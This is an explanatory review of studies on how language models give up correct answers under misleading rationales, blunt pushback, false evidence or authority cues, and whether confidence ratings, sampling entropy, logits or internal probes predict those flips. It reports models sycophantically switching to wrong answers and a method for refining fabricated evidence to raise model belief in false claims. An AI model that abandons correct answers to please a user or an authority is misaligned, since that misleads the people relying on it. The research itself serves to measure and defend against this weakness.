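Seven of the eight models adopted the wrong answer more often when a formal rebuttal included more reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.1, which lost 23.5% of its correct answers when shown the full reasoning, but about 10% when shown either the truncated reasoning or the answer alone. Wrong reasoning can therefore make a model much more likely to accept a wrong answer, as it did in the peer experiment.

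Tone had a larger effect than the rationale. The formal answer-only rebuttal and the blunt remark "The answer should be C" both name an answer without giving a reason, but models gave up correct answers at average rates that differed by 59 points. Adding a full argument to the formal rebuttal raised the average rate by only 29 points. DeepSeek V3 gave up 3.0% of its correct answers after the formal answer-only rebuttal, 27.5% after the formal rebuttal with a full argument, and 69.5% after the blunt remark.

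Several features of the prompts could have caused this. The formal version presented a lone letter as reasoning to assess, which may have made the lack of reasoning obvious, and it included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis. The blunt remark did neither, and a model may well have treated it as a correction to carry out. The speaker's confidence probably contributed too, since the version with "I think" was much less effective, just as hedging weakened the professor's note in Ni's experiment. Kim and Khashabi did not combine the blunt remark with an argument, so it is unknown how much a rationale adds to an already forceful assertion.

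Kim and Khashabi also had each model judge its original response and the full rebuttal side by side. Seven of the eight models chose the wrong rebuttal less often than in conversation, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 23.5% to 13.4% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.3% to 43.4%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 26.8% to 35.7%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the improvement to the change from conversation to evaluation. Another possible cause is that the judging prompt told the model to analyze both arguments before deciding, which may have given it room to catch bad reasoning, while the rebuttal prompt asked for a single answer letter.

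### From choices to degrees of belief

Ratings can show when a model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had 17 models rate the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. Such arguments point to circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, such as a dropped glass landing on a trampoline instead of a hard floor, but they add no new facts about the situation.

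Eight of the models came from OpenAI. These are their average ratings on one of the two question sets, CommonsenseQA:

| Answer rated | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.30 | 4.55 | 2.56 | 3.76 |
| Wrong | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.48 | 2.49 |

An argument for the wrong answer raised that answer's rating by a full point, but still left it well below the correct answer's original 4.30. An argument against the correct answer lowered its rating to 2.56, below the 3.27 for the wrong answer with an argument in its favor. The same reversal appears for the other nine models and on the second question set, Social IQA. The models rated each answer separately, so this does not prove that they would have chosen the wrong one. Still, the results suggest that a rationale could be especially effective if it argues against the right answer as well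 as for a wrong one.

Showing both arguments brought the ratings of correct and wrong answers closer together. Human raters behaved similarly to the models, except that an argument for a correct answer made people rate it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious as merely "plausible" may have introduced doubt.

Their analysis doesn't show that a firm initial opinion protects a model against persuasion. They found that answers with higher starting ratings tended to have lower values for the subsequent change, and they interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to stick to a first judgment. But they counted a fall in rating as a negative change, so the same pattern would appear if highly rated answers fell further. Those answers had more room to fall, and arguments against correct answers did cause the largest drops in the study.

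### Better-made falsehoods

If models responded only to the presence of support, improving false evidence would make little difference. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested this with a collection called MisBelief. GPT-4.1 altered real news articles to create 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty, ranging from blatant falsehoods to subtle distortions. It then drafted supporting evidence, reviewed the drafts for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote them to remove those conflicts while keeping the misleading message. Other models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average ratings were:

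| False claim | No evidence | Evidence from a baseline method | One round of refinement | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 3.65 |
| Hard to detect | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

GPT-5 rejected the plain claims, and the baseline evidence hardly changed its ratings. The refined evidence raised its rating of the subtle distortions from well below the middle of the scale to nearly 4. The other models showed the same pattern, and the average increase across the evaluation was 93%. In 29% of cases, the false evidence also changed a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, to a riskier one.

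These changes are sometimes reasonable. A model usually can't check a small distortion in a news story from memory, and several consistent reports would normally be a good reason to believe it. In Ni's experiment, by contrast, Qwen3.5-27B reliably knew the right answer. Prior knowledge may help models resist distortions here too. GPT-5's belief in subtly distorted claims rose from 1.67 to 3.21 for health and from 2.17 to 4.08 for sports. Wan and colleagues also report that reasoning models are more susceptible, but their only model in that category was Qwen-turbo, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave the subtle distortions a slightly higher final rating (4.07 versus 4.05).

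### How much the quality of the argument predicts

To measure argument quality directly, Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the original response and the full rebuttal, each out of 25, in 319 of the disagreements in their study. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original when the model being tested changed its answer, and 2.58 points lower when it did not. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 7 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, the difference in quality would predict persuasion with an AUROC of about 0.64.

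Even this modest figure is hard to apply to misleading rationales, because the sample included correct rebuttals, and correct reasoning probably received better scores. Some of the relationship may therefore come from models accepting good corrections rather than from differences among wrong arguments.

The peer experiment avoids this problem because the answer was always wrong. By itself, whether the peer sent generic text or a specific rationale predicts adoption with an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for Qwen3-Plus and 0.67 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, calculated with the formula for a two-valued signal. The content of an argument is therefore only a moderate predictor on its own, and models differ in how much it affects them. GPT-4o often adopted the wrong answer even when the text was generic, which is closer to a 2024 finding that models were swayed regardless of the explanation's quality,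 while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was clearly selective.

In both conditions, the same anonymous peer recommends the same answer, and a confidence rating collected before the message arrives must also be the same. A forecast based only on the source cue and the model's stated confidence would therefore give DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same risk of adopting the wrong answer in both conditions. The actual rate was 11.8% with generic text and 37.2% with a specific wrong rationale.

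## Confidence stated before the misleading reasoning

In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took problems that an early version of ChatGPT could solve correctly and argued with it for a wrong solution. ChatGPT was misled 22% to 70% of the time, depending on the kind of problem, and it often gave in even when it had been confident.

Those rates describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The study also inferred confidence from how consistently ChatGPT reached the right answer over repeated attempts, instead of asking it for a rating. Someone using a model usually has only one answer and any confidence the model states with it. A direct test would therefore ask for a rating first, then present misleading reasoning attributed to different sources, and check for each source whether the answers that changed had started with lower ratings.

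Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, came close to this design. They collected a confidence rating with the first answer and then sent misleading messages, some with a source cue. Because they reported the starting ratings for all the messages together, their results can show whether low confidence predicts a flip, but not whether it makes an authoritative source more likely to mislead the model.

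### Ratings given with the first answer

The study covered GPT-4o mini and five open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. Huang and colleagues kept only the 1,236 questions for which GPT-4o gave one answer a probability of at least 95%, to avoid questions with no clear answer.

GPT-4o then wrote messages in favor of the opposite answer. Some gave invented evidence, such as a rare mutation that could make one identical twin a boy and the other a girl. Others cited a prestigious institution, appealed to emotion or simply repeated the claim. Each conversation contained up to four such messages, and after each one the researchers asked the original question again in a separate prompt. Because each question had only two possible answers, a model that changed its answer always adopted the one the messages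 supported.

In one version of the experiment, the models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 along with each answer. The table covers answers that were correct at the start. The average for flipped answers combines those that changed after one, two, three or four messages, weighted by how many there were:

| Model | Share that flipped | Starting rating of flipped answers | Starting rating of answers that held |
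|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 4.17 | 4.56 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 70% | 4.24 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 83% | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 4.71 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 91% | 4.30 | 3.96 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 69% | 3.99 | 2.85 |

In the first four models, the answers the models kept had higher initial confidence ratings than the answers they changed, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Huang and colleagues did not report how widely individual ratings varied, so nobody can calculate an AUROC from their figures. If the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 to 0.61. With a standard deviation of half a point, the range would be about 0.61 to 0.71.

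The other two models showed the opposite relationship, with higher confidence in the answers they would later abandon. Qwen 2.5-7B gave an average rating of 2.85 to the answers it would keep and between 3.59 and 4.01 to those it would abandon, depending on how many messages it took to change the answer. Checking this model's low-rated answers would therefore mostly catch answers it would have kept anyway.

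The reversal might come from mixing questions from different subjects. When asked for ratings, Qwen 2.5-7B kept about 53% of its correct answers on general facts and only 5% on hate speech. If it also gave higher ratings on hate speech, its flipped answers could have a higher average rating even if low confidence predicted flips within each subject. The same mixing could also have produced some of the expected pattern in the first four models. Starting ratings for each subject would show whether this happened, but the published averages combine all three subjects.

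Llama 3.2-3B abandoned 2,473 of 2,704 correct answers, 82.5% of them after the first message. Predicting that every answer would flip would have been right about 91% of the time, which left little room for confidence to improve the prediction.

### Asking again during the argument

The models gave a new confidence rating after each message, and the rating after the first message separated the answers that fell to the second from those that held throughout more clearly than the initial rating did. In GPT-4o mini, the answers that fell to the second message started at 4.11, compared with 4.56 for those that held. After the first message, the ratings were 3.74 and 4.52, so the gap had grown from 0.45 to 0.78. In Qwen 2.5-72B, it grew from 0.24 to 0.58.

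Huang and colleagues conclude that confidence tends to fall before a model changes its answer, so a drop could serve as an early warning. This fits these two models, but not all six. In Llama 3.3-70B the gap after the first message was only 0.13, and in Mistral 7B answers about to flip had slightly higher ratings than those that held. Qwen 2.5-7B's confidence rose before some flips. For answers that flipped at the third message, its ratings went from 3.97 to 4.18 and then 4.25 before the flip.

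An early warning of this kind would also come too late for most failures, because 62% of flips across the six models happened at the first message, before there was a second rating.

### Asking for a rating can change the outcome

Asking for a confidence rating lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, compared with the same conversations without the request. The researchers had expected the request to increase resistance, because repeatedly expressing an attitude can strengthen it in people.

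The size of the effect varied enormously. With persuasion but no extra tactics, these are some of the shares of correct answers that survived all four messages:

| Model and questions | Without a rating | With a rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general facts | 84.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, hate speech | 88.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, hate speech | 61.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral 7B, medical research | 4.7% | 28.1% |
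| Llama 3.2-3B, hate speech | 4.7% | 19.1% |

Qwen 2.5-72B did worse when asked to state its confidence, by 6 to 25 percentage points, under every tactic on every question set. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B, which resisted very little on most questions even without the request, often did better with it. Asking for confidence therefore doesn't reliably weaken a model, but it can change the behavior that the stated confidence is supposed to predict. A flip rate measured without the request may be wrong for a system that asks for confidence.

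Asking GPT-4o mini for confidence ratings made it much more likely to abandon correct answers on general facts when a note presented the speaker as a supervisor. It kept 82.5% of its correct answers with the note alone, and 40.2% when it was also asked for ratings. Without the note, asking for ratings lowered the share by only about one point. On medical questions with the note, it lowered the share by about three points. Qwen 2.5-7B resisted the supervisor slightly better on general facts when it had to give ratings.

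Nobody knows why the request has these effects. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might expose hidden doubt, that the ratings might have little connection to anything stable in the model, or that producing a number might make it harder for the model to keep its answer. The earlier ratings are unlikely to have influenced the models' later answers, because the researchers left the answers to their checking questions out of the conversation, so the models normally could not see them. If that rule also applied in the version with ratings, the effect would have to come from the wording of the checking question.

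A useful control would be to ask the model for some other number, such as an estimate of the question's reading level. If that lowered resistance just as much, the cause would be the extra task or the changed format rather than anything about confidence.

Some models still gave way more often when they had to give confidence ratings, even after training against persuasion. The researchers trained each model on 400 examples in which it had given way, paired with responses that identified the persuasive tactic and kept the right answer. GPT-4o mini then kept about 99% of its correct answers with or without ratings. Mistral 7B kept 79.3% without ratings and 51.2% with them, and Qwen 2.5-72B kept 63.1% without ratings and 33.9% with them.

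### Ratings given after the contradiction

Confidence looks more informative when a model states it after reading the misleading input. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about obscure ones. In the main version, the conversation included the model's own earlier answer, and the user then said they had found a source that gave a different answer. The model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer.

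On the obscure questions, the average confidence rating was 2.98 when models followed the false source, 3.70 when they hedged or gave a third answer, and 4.42 when they kept to the correct answer. The gap of 1.44 between following and resisting is several times larger than the gaps between starting ratings in the persuasion study, though the two studies used different scales, models and questions.

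The timing probably explains much of this. The model gives its rating after writing out its reasoning about the false claim, so the rating is no longer a forecast, and the model may in effect have already decided. A rating of 2 followed by the source's answer may mean that the model doesn't know the answer and is deferring to the source.

The relationship also depended on how the researcher combined the data. Jeripity Venkata tested eight configurations, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each with and without extended reasoning. Across all the questions and prompts, six of the eight were more likely to follow the false source when their confidence was lower, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.23. (Zero means no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one.) These correlations would translate to AUROCs of roughly 0.59 to 0.63 if the ratings followed a bell curve. The other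 two configurations, both Claude, had correlations close to zero.

Some of that weakness comes from one version of the prompt, which told the model to answer only from the document. Following the document was then correct, and a model could reasonably report high confidence because the rating was about what the document said. When the analysis left this version out and used only obscure questions, GPT-4o's correlation strengthened from −0.23 to −0.73 and Claude's from almost nothing to −0.59.

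Jeripity Venkata explains Claude's near-zero overall figure differently. Another version of the prompt instructed models to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Claude often followed the document anyway and reported high confidence, which the paper says canceled out the normal relationship. But the analysis that produced the −0.59 included those responses, so the document-only prompts are a likelier cause of the near-zero figure.

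All of these correlations exclude responses that neither followed the false source nor gave the correct answer, which made up 22% to 51% of responses to obscure questions in the main version. A forecaster cannot exclude these responses, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

### Correctness and flips in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which might make their confidence more trustworthy. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* tested nine of them on 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, the model faced eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise and a suggested wrong answer.

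In this study, the researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, not from a confidence it stated. The results are therefore less direct evidence about self-reports.

Confidence stated before the misleading reasoning barely predicted whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.57 in one version of the results and 0.54 in another. The correlation also changes sign between versions (0.07 and −0.08), and neither value is statistically significant.

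It was also poor at predicting which correct answers would flip under challenge. Sorted into thirds by confidence, the correct answers flipped at these rates:

| Confidence | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 9.3% |
| Middle third | 6.7% |
| Highest third | 6.2% |

Another version of the results puts the flip rate in the least confident third at 8.8%. The flip rate falls as confidence rises, as one would hope, but checking only the least confident third would catch about 42% of the flips, compared with 33% for a random third. The three rates imply an AUROC of about 0.55. Each third contained fewer than 200 answers, so the most and least confident thirds had roughly 12 and 18 flips, a difference that chance could easily produce.

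Model identity would have been a much better predictor of changed answers than stated confidence. GPT-OSS-120B changed 5% of its initially correct answers at least once during the eight challenges, while Claude 4.5 changed 52%. Claude 4.5 also had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, at 94.9%, so being right more often did not make it less likely to change a correct answer.

### Why the confidence-based defense failed

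The same study tested Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG), a defense that depends on confidence being informative. The research group had introduced CARG in a 2025 paper, *Firm or Fickle?*. After each answer, CARG calculates the model's confidence and writes the number into the conversation, so the model has it when the next challenge arrives. This is meant to make the model defend high-confidence answers and reconsider low-confidence ones. The researchers reported that CARG kept accuracy high and stable in standard models.

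For reasoning models, they compared several ways of supplying the number. Accuracy averaged over the challenges to GPT-5.1 was:

| Number placed in the conversation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.5% |
| Confidence from the whole response | 98.4% |
| Confidence from the answer alone | 98.3% |
| A random number | 98.9% |

A random number protected the model's answers slightly better than its real confidence did. The researchers suggest that real confidence protects answers that were already secure but not vulnerable ones, while random numbers spread the protection evenly. They compare this to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training to make it more robust.

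A difference of 0.4 percentage points is weak evidence for this explanation. Elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-5.1's average accuracy with no number added is 98.9%, the same as with random numbers. The safer conclusion is that none of the numbers made a detectable difference. Because the model was right 98.5% of the time, a defense also had little room to improve its accuracy. Claude 4.5, whose accuracy averaged 86.3% across the challenges, would have left much more room for improvement.

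The researchers blame overconfidence, arguing that a model talks itself into certainty as it writes a long justification. Their confidence values did bunch together, with an average of 96.1% and a range from 78% to 100%. But the formula for confidence in the answer alone would produce much of this bunching by itself. It takes the probabilities of five pieces of text, "The", "correct", "answer", the colon and the chosen letter, and calculates their geometric mean:

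$$\text{confidence}=(p_1\times p_2\times p_3\times p_4\times p_5)^{1/5}$$

The prompt requires this phrase, so the first four probabilities should be close to 1. If they are exactly 1 and the model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.5, the formula yields $0.5^{1/5}$, or 87%. A model guessing blindly among four options, with a probability of 0.25 on each, would score 76%. An average of 96% could reflect a probability of about 0.82 on the letter itself.

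If a model was evenly split on an answer, seeing "87%" next to it would encourage the model to defend it. The compression doesn't explain the low AUROCs, because the formula preserves the order of the answers as long as the first four probabilities barely vary. The ranking was also poor, for unknown reasons.

### What a confidence rating responds to

Stated ratings also cluster, even without a formula. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, 91% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings were 5 out of 5. Other researchers found similarly repeated top scores on scales from 0 to 100. A small change in the request's wording can also move a rating across a cutoff without changing the answer.

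Ratings may also depend more on how famous a question's subject is than on whether the model knows the answer. Models in the same experiment typically gave a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with the subject's Wikipedia page views and with whether the model had answered that question correctly without the misleading source. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.31 with page views and 0.21 with correct answers. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick also correlated more strongly with page views, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated about equally with both.

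Fame is a reasonable guide, since models usually know more about famous subjects, but it doesn't help distinguish an easy question about Beethoven from a hard one. Among the obscure subjects, where fame no longer helped, ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with whether the models knew the fact, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

A distracting detail can distort how difficult a problem seems. In a 2026 study of economics exam questions, adding a red herring made problems seem easier but increased errors. If a confidence rating follows this false sense of ease, it will be highest on the problems that most need caution.

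Models can misjudge their ability on a whole task as badly as on a single question. In an experiment described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Gemini predicted that it would recognize about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It recognized fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognized more than 14. ChatGPT averaged 12.5 on the same 20, so many of the sketches were recognizable.

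Better calibration would not necessarily solve the problem, because a confidence rating can accurately estimate the chance of being right and still have little influence on what the model does when someone disagrees. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their behavior when challenged, and found that they often stubbornly defended answers they had rated with low confidence. Neither a model's general ability nor its calibration fully explained this mismatch. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was well calibrated, sometimes behaved less consistently than much smaller and weaker open models.

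A single confidence rating might also miss the danger even in a model that acts on its beliefs, because whether a rationale for B succeeds depends on how plausible the model finds B as well as how sure it is of A. The two should be linked, since the probabilities of competing answers should add up to no more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tested this by showing Qwen3-8B possible answers to a question one at a time and asking whether each was correct. The researchers measured its confidence in each answer from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", then added up these confidence scores.

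The total was often greater than 1, and it tended to be higher on questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly. The researchers call this suggestibility, meaning that when the model lacks firm knowledge, it tends to endorse whatever answer it is shown. For example, a model might report 90% confidence in A when asked about A and 80% in B when asked about B. Someone who saw only the first number would think the model was sure of A, although it would accept B almost as readily.

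## Measures of uncertainty that do not rely on the model's word

Researchers can measure a model's uncertainty without relying on its stated confidence. They can ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree, read the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, or examine its internal calculations. These measures provide the clearest evidence that uncertain models are more likely to accept misleading reasoning.

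### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, according to its probabilities, so a model that only leans toward A will sometimes answer B. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, used this variation to measure the uncertainty of seven models on exam questions in medicine, economics and business. Each model answered a four-option version of a question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. The researchers summarized the spread of answers with a quantity called entropy:

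$$H=-\sum_{a} p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of attempts that chose option $a$. The entropy is 0 if every attempt gives the same answer, 1 if the attempts split evenly between two options, and 2 if they split evenly among all four. The researchers counted a model as certain only when the entropy was exactly 0, so one different answer in 100 was enough to classify it as uncertain.

They then reminded the model of its first answer, offered a new option E that was always wrong, and asked it to choose between the two. The message told the model to consider E but gave no argument for it, so the experiment measured responses to a suggestion rather than to a misleading rationale. These are the average rates at which the seven models switched to E:

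| Subject | Certain | Uncertain | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 10.6 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 10.6 |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 27.5 |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.7 |

Models differ widely around these averages. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the economics questions when it was certain and 77.2% when it was uncertain. Olmo 3.1 32B was often uncertain, but this made almost no difference to how often it switched on medical treatment (10.9% versus 11.0%) or business (4.9% versus 4.6%).

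Some of the extra switching may be harmless. Guo and colleagues counted every switch, whether the first answer was right or wrong, and an uncertain model is more likely to have started with a wrong one.

Even a 70-point gap in switch rate doesn't predict switching well if the model is uncertain about few questions. Llama's overall switch rate in economics was 9.9%, which implies that it was uncertain about only 4% of the questions. Those questions produced about a third of its switches, so a two-valued signal (certain or uncertain) has an AUROC of about 0.66. No combination of model and subject in the study scores higher. Using the exact entropy instead would probably improve the forecast, because Llama's switch rate kept rising with entropy and came close to 100% near the maximum.

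### How plausible the suggestion is

Guo and colleagues describe one model's switching as "pure sycophancy", meaning that the model gives in to the user despite having no doubt. Their experiment can't fully support that label, because a model that picks A every time from options A to D has not yet evaluated E and may rate it higher.

Their test of plausibility suggests that this happens. The questions originally had ten options, so the researchers could rank the nine wrong ones by how often each model chose them. They built one version in which E was the most popular wrong option and another in which it was the least popular. Models switched more often to the popular option, even when they had been certain of their answer among the first four. On these questions, a randomly chosen wrong option generally drew no more switches than the least popular one, because models almost never choose most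 of the wrong options.

The comparison is imperfect because the version with a popular E also had more popular wrong options in the original list. Still, it supports the idea that a forecast needs to include how attractive the wrong answer is.

The same study also tested a source cue by attributing the suggestion of E to a panel of senior economists in one version of the economics questions. This raised the switch rates of Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B even when they were certain. For GPT-5.4, it only made switching rise more steeply with uncertainty, and for Olmo 3.1 32B it did both. An expert label may therefore mislead one model most on questions it is unsure about, and another about equally on all questions.

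### Why certain answers still produce many flips

Huang and Zhang found an even larger effect of uncertainty in about 760,000 conversation replays across eleven frontier models. They used each model's 21 answers to each of 240 moral dilemmas to measure how close the dilemma was to the model's decision boundary, the point at which the model would be equally likely to give either verdict.

A dilemma counted as near the boundary if at least four of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest. When a user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, the effect was 39.7 points larger on these dilemmas than on those where all 21 answers agreed. For a mild challenge that named no verdict, the difference was 36.5 points. Both figures are averages over ten of the models. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and its verdicts did not shift at any level of uncertainty.

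Yet in the three models that the stated opinion moved most, about half of the total effect came from dilemmas on which the model had been unanimous. Both findings can hold because a total depends on the number of dilemmas as well as the effect on each one:

$$\text{average effect}=\sum_{\text{groups}}\frac{\text{dilemmas in the group}}{\text{all dilemmas}}\times\text{effect in the group}$$

Claude Sonnet 5 had only ten dilemmas near the boundary. The stated opinion moved it by 91.7 points on these, but they contributed $10/240\times 91.7$, or 3.8 points, to its overall average of 25.5. Unanimous dilemmas contributed more because there were far more of them, although the effect on them was 17.5 points. The reported counts of unanimous dilemmas run from 175 to 223, and 180 would contribute $180/240\times 17.5$, or 13.1 points, about half of the total. The remainder came from dilemmas in between.

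The economics questions show the same pattern. Llama 3.3 70B was far more likely to switch when it was uncertain, but about two thirds of its switches came from questions it had been certain about. It therefore makes sense to check the uncertain answers first, but checking only those would miss most of the switches.

Unanimous answers may also differ in ways that sampling can't detect. A model that gives A a probability of 99% has a roughly 81% chance of answering A 21 times in a row, and one at 99.99% will almost always do so. But the odds in favor of A are 99 to 1 for the first model and 9,999 to 1 for the second. A message that made the odds 150 times worse would flip the first model's answer but leave the second's well in favor of A. A message of fixed strength could therefore flip many of the answers closest to the boundary and also some that looked completely certain.

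The effect of being near the boundary depends on the task. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely moved. Near the boundary, the stated opinion moved them 61 and 65 points less than on moral dilemmas. It moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 68 to 75 points almost everywhere on arithmetic. The moral dilemmas had no agreed right answers, so a flip there was a change of verdict rather than a mistake.

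Another, more basic limit of repeated sampling is that it measures how consistent a model is, not whether it is right. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that even the most impressive model might be confidently wrong.

### Reading the probabilities directly

A model's probabilities can distinguish 99% from 99.99% in a single attempt. The study of city latitudes by Kumaran and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and University College London, relied on these probabilities. Before a model chooses its next piece of text, it calculates a score for every candidate, called a logit. The researchers took the scores for the answer letters and converted them to confidence:

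$$\text{confidence}_i=\frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for answer $i$, and values of $\tau$ above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. The researchers chose $\tau$ so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible, which gave $\tau = 3.3$ for Gemma 3 12B. If the score for A is 3.3 higher than the score for B, the model's unadjusted probability of A is 96%, but the adjusted confidence is 73%.

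How often Gemma changed its mind also depended on whether its first answer stayed in the conversation. The researchers either left the answer visible or replaced it with "xx". These are the shares of answers that Gemma changed:

| Advice from another model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Average over opposing, supporting and no advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |

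Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. Without advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see.

Gemma wasn't simply copying the text. In a task that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these replaced answers but only 8.8% of its real ones. The effect also disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so seeing an answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer appeared to be its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from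 a user.

When Gemma could see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence twice as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, even after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer. With the first answer hidden, supporting advice moved its confidence about 1.1 times as far as it should. This asymmetry suggests that Gemma overreacted to contradiction in particular, not to advice in general. GPT-4o also stuck to visible answers and gave opposing advice too much weight. OpenAI's o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers could not compare it with Bayes' rule because its scores were unavailable.

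These results are good evidence that a model's prior uncertainty can predict whether it will change its mind, when combined with the advice it receives and the format of the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues built a statistical model from these three factors using factual questions, and it closely fitted Gemma's behavior on school mathematics problems without further adjustment. But the advice consisted of an answer and a percentage for the adviser's accuracy. A misleading rationale comes with no such percentage, and its persuasiveness is much harder to quantify.

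### Where a stated rating comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied what happens inside Gemma 3 27B when it rates its answers to trivia questions. They found that token probabilities and stated confidence mostly measure different things.

The prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. The researchers intervened on that state in several ways:

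- They pushed it in a direction associated with high or low confidence, and Gemma's rating rose or fell accordingly.
- They replaced it with the state from a different question. A state from a high-confidence answer raised a low rating, and a state from a low-confidence answer reduced a high one.
- They stopped the point where Gemma writes its rating from drawing on the line break. This changed about 21% of ratings in a short version of the prompt. Cutting off access to the question and answer instead changed about 10%, no more than a control.

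Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it finishes writing it, and to retrieve that evaluation later if asked for a rating. The researchers found broadly similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Interventions just before the answer begins had no effect, which suggests that the evaluation is separate from the process that produces the answer.

This would explain why stated confidence differs from token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words accounted for only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while its internal state at the line break accounted for 38%. Token probabilities and ratings were about equally good at identifying correct answers (AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71), so each must contain some information that the other lacks.

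Stated confidence and token probabilities may also be useful for predicting different things. Kumaran found that stated confidence mainly predicted whether a model would keep or withdraw an answer, while token probabilities tracked whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence may not be the better predictor of persuasion, even though persuasion depends partly on commitment, because deciding alone whether to keep an answer is a different task from defending it against an argument.

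### What internal signals can predict

A model's internal evaluation might contain more information than its rating expresses. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking Gemma 3 27B to check its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and then answer again. Gemma got 75.5% right at first and 79.2% on the second attempt. When checking, it accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

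The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal state at the line break after the answer. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, and token probabilities had 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

Predicting which errors Gemma could fix was harder. Of the 856 wrong answers it changed, about a third became correct. Stated confidence predicted which changes were corrections with an AUROC of 0.52, and a combination of all the outward signals did no better than chance. The probe reached 0.61. It did better with Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77) and when Gemma judged whether one sentence followed from another (0.86). A model's internal states therefore contain some information about which errors it can correct that is missing from its ratings, though the advantage was small in the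 main test.

One version of these experiments presented Gemma with wrong answers it had not written, though nobody argued with it in any of them. Gemma separated right from wrong much more easily when the wrong answer was unrelated to the question than when it was a close alternative. Its score for this ability, $d'$, was 5.08 for unrelated answers and 2.57 for the most plausible ones. This agrees with the finding that plausible suggestions cause more switching.

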